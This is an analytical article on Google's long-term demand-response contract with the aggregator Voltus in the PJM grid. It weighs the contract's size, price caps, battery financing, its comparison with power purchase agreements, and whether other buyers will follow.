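The Illinois definition of "new" capacity includes demand-side measures, so it is more favorable to Google's approach. PJM's July plan cites a New Jersey law as an example of a state program that can reduce a large user's forecast peak. Such a program seems better suited to a data center that reduces its own load than to one that pays others to reduce theirs.

The 13 governors agreed in January to use their authority to assign costs to data centers and protect households, so states and utilities are the most likely to give Google any credit. St. John reports that the contract's length lets Google show them that the capacity will be available for years.

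### Two worries about data center growth

Aggregators worry that new data centers will drive existing customers out of demand response. Smith of CPower warns that PJM could routinely need hundreds of hours of reductions a year if large users don't bring capacity. He wants PJM to call on enrolled customers only after it has curtailed data centers that don't bring capacity, as the rejected plan would have done.

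The effect on a factory could be large. A nominal megawatt of demand response earns about $108,000 for capacity in 2028/29, before the aggregator's share. That comes to $2,700 for each megawatt-hour the factory doesn't use if PJM calls for 40 hours of reductions, but only $360 if it calls for 300. Adding an energy payment of $1,425 per megawatt-hour brings the totals to about $4,100 and $1,800. A factory that loses $2,000 for every megawatt-hour it gives up would therefore make money at 40 hours but lose money at 300.

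Hundreds of hours would far exceed recent experience. Even the Baltimore customers called on most in summer 2025 faced only about 39 hours. CPower would also benefit commercially if data centers had to buy capacity and could choose demand response. Still, the danger is real if demand keeps growing faster than supply. FERC's decision also removed the protection PJM had proposed for enrolled customers.

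Consumer advocates worry more about who pays for the growth. Advocates from five states said FERC's June order on large users failed to address the cost of network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. A contract like Google's doesn't cover those upgrades, because capacity payments don't pay for power lines. In October, the US Department of Energy urged PJM to track whether planned projects open, shrink or disappear, so that PJM can assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, as Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

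These two worries can conflict. PJM's plan would have protected enrolled factories by cutting power to data centers first, but it also offered the data centers up to about $1,140 for each megawatt-hour they gave up. The July version would have collected that money from other customers in the area, because PJM reasoned that they would benefit from the cuts. A household could fairly object to paying a data center to relieve a shortage that data centers had caused.

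Google has joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, along with 37 other data center companies. PJM quotes the pledge as committing signatories to "build, bring, or buy the new generation resources and electricity" they need, from "new or otherwise additive power plants". A home battery might fit that description, but it would be harder to argue that a supermarket dimming its lights does.

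## What "turning point" means and whether the claim holds

Google's contract with Voltus changes how one buyer pays for distributed energy resources, but it is too early to call it a turning point for the market. St. John's October report describes Google as the only data center developer that has publicly joined Voltus's program. The 1,170 megawatts are less than 4% of the demand that PJM expects large new users to add by the early 2030s.

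The phrase comes from Howland, who reported on 22 October that industry sources think such contracts "signal a turning point for distributed resources in energy markets". That could mean that distributed resources are now large enough to stand in for power plants, or that long contracts will finance them, as such contracts financed wind and solar farms. Those who publicly argue that this is a turning point mostly mean the financing.

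### Who makes the case

Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, compares the contracts to the power purchase agreements that, in Trabish's summary, "revolutionized" large solar and wind projects. She has a commercial interest in the comparison because Voltus sells the contracts. Two weeks before the October announcement, the company raised $225 million in a round led by Generation Investment Management, and it aims to grow from about 9 gigawatts to 20 by 2030.

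Google's former head of global energy, Caroline Golin, said Voltus could offer a contract that looked like "every other PPA we've ever signed", according to Latitude Media. Golin knows what Google looks for in a contract, but she was also describing a strategy from her own time there. In June, Google called the first agreement an "industry-leading scalable blueprint", and the announcement promised "a repeatable path for other large energy users to follow", Utility Dive reported. Google benefits if utilities and regulators accept such contracts as an answer to complaints about data centers.

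Guernsey described steadier growth in June 2025, telling S&P Global (2025) that the industry had grown as much during the first Trump administration as under Biden. Wood Mackenzie estimated that North America had 37.5 gigawatts of virtual power plants, according to Heatmap News, which was 13.7%, or about 4.5 gigawatts, more than the year before. Google's October agreement would add 270 to 360 megawatts a year, equal to 6% to 8% of that growth.

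### How big the contract is

| Compared with | Megawatts | Google's 1,170 megawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Demand response registered in PJM for 2025/26 | 8,821 | 13% |
| PJM's capacity shortfall for 2028/29 | 6,831 | 17% |
| Virtual power plants in North America | 37,500 | 3% |
| New demand from large users in PJM by the early 2030s | 30,000 to 34,000 | 3% to 4% |
| PJM's recent peak demand | 162,600 | 0.7% |

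The shares are approximate because some of these figures are in nominal megawatts and others in accredited megawatts.

The contract is large for a demand response portfolio but small next to the growth in demand that St. John cites from PJM's forecast. Even if all 1,170 megawatts are accredited, PJM would need 24 to 27 contracts of this size to cover that growth.

That many contracts would also change the service. One gigawatt of reductions is needed only in the few hours closest to the peak. Thirty gigawatts would have to lower a 160-gigawatt peak to 130, and demand exceeds 130 gigawatts for many more hours, so customers would have to respond more often and for longer. PJM would probably also give each promised megawatt less credit. Demand response can cover part of the growth cheaply but can't replace most of the power plants the growth requires.

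### The argument for a turning point

The financing argument doesn't depend on the size of this one contract. It rests on four premises:

1. Capacity for peak hours will stay scarce in PJM.
2. A buyer that can clearly afford it has committed through 2040, whereas the auction sets a price for only one year.
3. The contracted income will pay for batteries that yearly prices would not.
4. Other large electricity users will sign similar contracts.

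Google's contract could succeed even if the last premise is false. A turning point for the market could not.

### Whether capacity will stay scarce

PJM is short of capacity now, and 30 gigawatts of new demand would require about 28 gigawatts of accredited supply. It is much less certain that the shortage will last until 2040. When utilities lowered their forecasts in autumn 2026, PJM's planned backstop procurement shrank from 6,831 megawatts to possibly 630 megawatts, a drop more than five times the size of Google's contract.

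New supply could ease the shortage too. Utility Dive reports that utilities across the country expect to spend more than $1 trillion over five years, a significant part of it on gas-fired plants. Data center developers are also building their own gas plants, which reduces or eliminates the capacity they need from the grid. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview of 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects in the United States, up from 20 gigawatts in summer 2025.

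Many of those plants may never run. Sheldon Kimber, who heads the Google-owned power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the pipeline is crowded "largely with trash". Some existing plants have had cracked turbines or lost power, and one data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. If on-site gas proves unreliable, developers will rely more on the grid, and capacity will stay scarce for longer.

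The price cap also limits what a buyer can save by signing a long contract. Suppose a data center company agrees to pay $400 per megawatt per day and its utility credits it with the auction price. For 2028/29, it would pay $75 more than the capped price of $325. PJM's simulated price without the cap was $554.72, which would have saved the company about $155 under the same contract. For 1,170 megawatts, the company would lose $32 million in a year with the cap and save $66 million without it.

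The price cap should apply through 2029/30, so most of Google's contract comes after it ends, when the capacity price could rise much higher. The price could also fall sharply, as it did before 2024/25, when it was less than a tenth of today's. A fixed price would protect Voltus and its customers from such a fall, but other data center companies would then have little reason to sign at that price.

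### How firm Google's commitment is

The contract's length is the best-supported part of the argument. PJM's auction has never offered an aggregator a commitment of similar length. Google's Amanda Peterson Corio told Utility Dive in June that the company designs "structures today that 10 years from now we're still going to like".

The published terms don't include how much Google must pay if its plans change. St. John writes that the companies are "going after" a gigawatt, which could describe either a fixed purchase or a target. Voltus can borrow against the contract if Google has to pay for 1,170 megawatts every year, but a lender would count on much less revenue if Google pays only for what Voltus enrolls or can leave early.

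Google's credit also backs only its payments to Voltus, which then pays the customers. A business that borrows to buy a battery depends on Voltus staying solvent through 2040, unless Google has promised to step in.

### Whether the income would pay for batteries

Suppose a business installs a 1-megawatt battery at the start of 2028 and keeps 70% of the capacity revenue. At the 2026/27 auction price and a 90% accreditation rate, it would receive about $75,700 a year. A lender charging 8% interest could lend about $600,000 against 13 years of that income. If only the first year's price were certain, the lender could safely lend about $70,000. PJM's price floor would add some guaranteed income, but probably only until May 2030.

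The long contract would cover half the cost of a hypothetical $1.2 million battery. The business would have to recover the rest through lower electricity bills, reserve sales or the value of backup power. The contract would make a large difference to a battery that was already nearly worth buying, but it wouldn't make every battery worth buying.

This calculation depends on PJM's accreditation rules. At the 57% rate for four-hour batteries that take part as storage, the business would receive about $47,900 a year and could borrow about $380,000. It is unknown whether Voltus passes the accreditation risk on to the businesses that own the batteries.

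Voltus couldn't buy many batteries itself. At $1.2 million per megawatt, its $225 million would buy fewer than 190 megawatts, even if it spent nothing on staff or software. Customers and their lenders would have to supply most of the money.

Much of the capacity may not need this kind of financing. *It's BYOCapacity, not BYOGeneration* (Wang, 2026), a summary of a session with Guernsey, describes the program as "unlocking flexible capacity already available on the grid". A factory that already owns its machines needs controls and an incentive to stop them, but not a 13-year loan. People outside the companies don't know what share of the capacity is batteries, so they can't tell how much new equipment the contract finances.

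### The comparison with power purchase agreements

Under a power purchase agreement, a buyer agrees to take energy from a wind farm or other generator at a price set in advance. According to the Government of Jersey's *PPAs and VPPAs*, these contracts include penalties for not meeting the terms and usually last 5 to 20 years. Developers borrow against the promised income to pay for construction. The consultancy E3 (2024) expects the vast majority of clean energy projects to keep needing these long-term contracts.

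Google's contract with Voltus resembles these agreements in its length and in its purpose of making income predictable. What Google buys is quite different:

| | Wind or solar power purchase agreement | Google's contract with Voltus |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Energy | Readiness to reduce grid demand in a shortage |
| Proof of delivery | Metered output, hour by hour | Mostly load below a reference level, during calls and tests |
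| Source | Usually one wind or solar farm | Probably thousands of homes and businesses |
| Main risk to delivery | Weather and equipment failure | Customers who close, leave or don't respond |

A wind farm's meter takes 8,760 hourly readings a year, and the buyer pays for the electricity it records. If PJM doesn't call on an enrolled factory to cut its power use that year, the factory might have to demonstrate a reduction only in a two-hour test, which it could pass because it was already idle.

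A battery narrows the gap because a meter can record how much power the battery discharges. But PJM measures the load of the whole site. If a factory's battery supplies 1 megawatt while its machines start using 1 megawatt more, the factory still draws as much power from the grid as before.

Lenders can estimate a wind farm's output in 2038 from decades of weather records. They would find it much harder to predict whether a food factory will still be open that year, let alone willing to pause production on a hot afternoon. E3 notes that even equipment failures and unexpected weather make clean energy projects harder to finance. A large portfolio helps, since Voltus can replace a factory that closes, but then the lender relies on Voltus's ability to find customers.

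The two kinds of contract also serve different purposes. Google needs energy to run its data centers and capacity to get through the peaks, so neither contract can replace the other. On 6 October, Google signed a 20-year agreement with the power company Constellation for 890 megawatts of nuclear power, Stan reports. At 90% of full output, that capacity would produce about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. If PJM called on all 1,170 of Voltus's megawatts for 40 hours, that would save 46,800 megawatt-hours, less than 1% as much.

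Guernsey's comparison therefore holds for the form of the contract and, for batteries, partly for the financing. It is weakest as a prediction. Wind turbines and solar panels got cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Batteries may continue to get cheaper too, but persuading customers to sign up probably gets harder, because aggregators tend to sign the most willing ones first.

### Whether other buyers will follow

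Google has funded another virtual power plant, in California. *Google bankrolls PG&E virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the utility Pacific Gas & Electric is working with Google and the nonprofit Rewiring America to enroll tens of thousands of new and existing devices. The utility calls the program a proof of concept for privately funded capacity and may later extend it to businesses. In March, Google signed an agreement with the Michigan utility DTE Energy that includes 350 megawatts of demand response. These deals show that Google wants to repeat the approach in other regions, but they don't add a buyer other than Google.

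Rival sellers expect more demand. On 24 June, the solar installer Sunrun, Tesla and the energy platform Renew Home offered more than 16 gigawatts to data center companies and utilities (Bonner 2026, *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*). They would combine hundreds of thousands of home batteries with more than 8 million thermostats and other devices. They plan to allocate the capacity first come, first served, which suggests that much of it was still for sale.

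Besides contributing to the grid generally, their offer would help data centers avoid cutbacks. A data center would pay for capacity from nearby homes, and in a shortage the utility would call on those homes instead, according to Latitude Media. That would be valuable wherever a utility can require data centers to use less power. In PJM, FERC's October decision blocked the regional plan that would have given many data centers a reason to pay for this protection.

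The lack of a reward is the main obstacle to more contracts. At the 2026/27 auction price, capacity for a 100-megawatt data center costs $11.3 million a year. An owner that also paid Voltus that price and got no credit from the utility would pay $22.6 million. A competitor without such a contract would pay $11.3 million and could connect just as quickly. It would also benefit if Google's megawatts made blackouts less likely.

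Some companies may pay anyway. Those that signed the White House's pledge could use a contract with an aggregator to show progress quickly. States could also start giving credit for such contracts. If another large company signed a long contract without receiving that credit, it would be good evidence for a turning point, because it would show that the model appeals to more than one company.

Utilities and retailers could become buyers too, by paying for capacity through PJM's backstop procurement. Its contracts of up to 15 years would give batteries the same kind of income as Google's contract. Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home have said they would provide over 1 gigawatt if PJM accepted them, and Voltus is also interested. But if PJM buys only 630 megawatts, the three companies' offer alone would exceed the whole purchase.

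### Whether sellers can find enough customers

More buyers would help only if aggregators could enroll enough homes and businesses. Golin said other sellers needed Google's help to find customers, while Voltus did not. That is a good reason to choose Voltus, but it also suggests few companies were ready to supply a contract this large.

To reach 20 gigawatts by the end of 2030, Voltus has to add about 11 gigawatts in four years. That is 2.75 gigawatts a year, nearly three times its 2025 pace and about 60% of the recent annual growth of all virtual power plants in North America. Voltus has partnered with Octopus Energy to reach households, and higher payments should also help. In Canary Media's *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home team up on massive 16GW virtual power plant*, Sunrun's Dickson argues that the more data centers pay for capacity, the more companies can offer the people who provide it.

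Payments to customers could be large by the standards of home energy programs. Sunrun and Renew Home have paid customers nearly $70 million through their existing programs, according to Canary Media. Customers in Google's full portfolio would receive about $98 million a year at the 2026/27 auction price if they kept 70%.

Even so, the sellers' headline totals overstate how much is available where data centers are growing. Of the 16 gigawatts that Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home advertise, a little over 300 megawatts were ready in Virginia in June, and the companies expect at least 500 by 2030. Chris Rauscher of Sunrun told Utility Dive that the solar and battery customers are concentrated in Texas, California and Virginia. Of those states, only Virginia is in PJM, and a battery in Texas can't help PJM during a shortage.

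The totals can also overlap. The home batteries that Sunrun has agreed to supply to Voltus may already be part of the 16 gigawatts. If Sunrun supplies 50 megawatts to Google through Voltus, it can't also sell that capacity to another data center company, but Sunrun and Voltus could both include it in their announcements.
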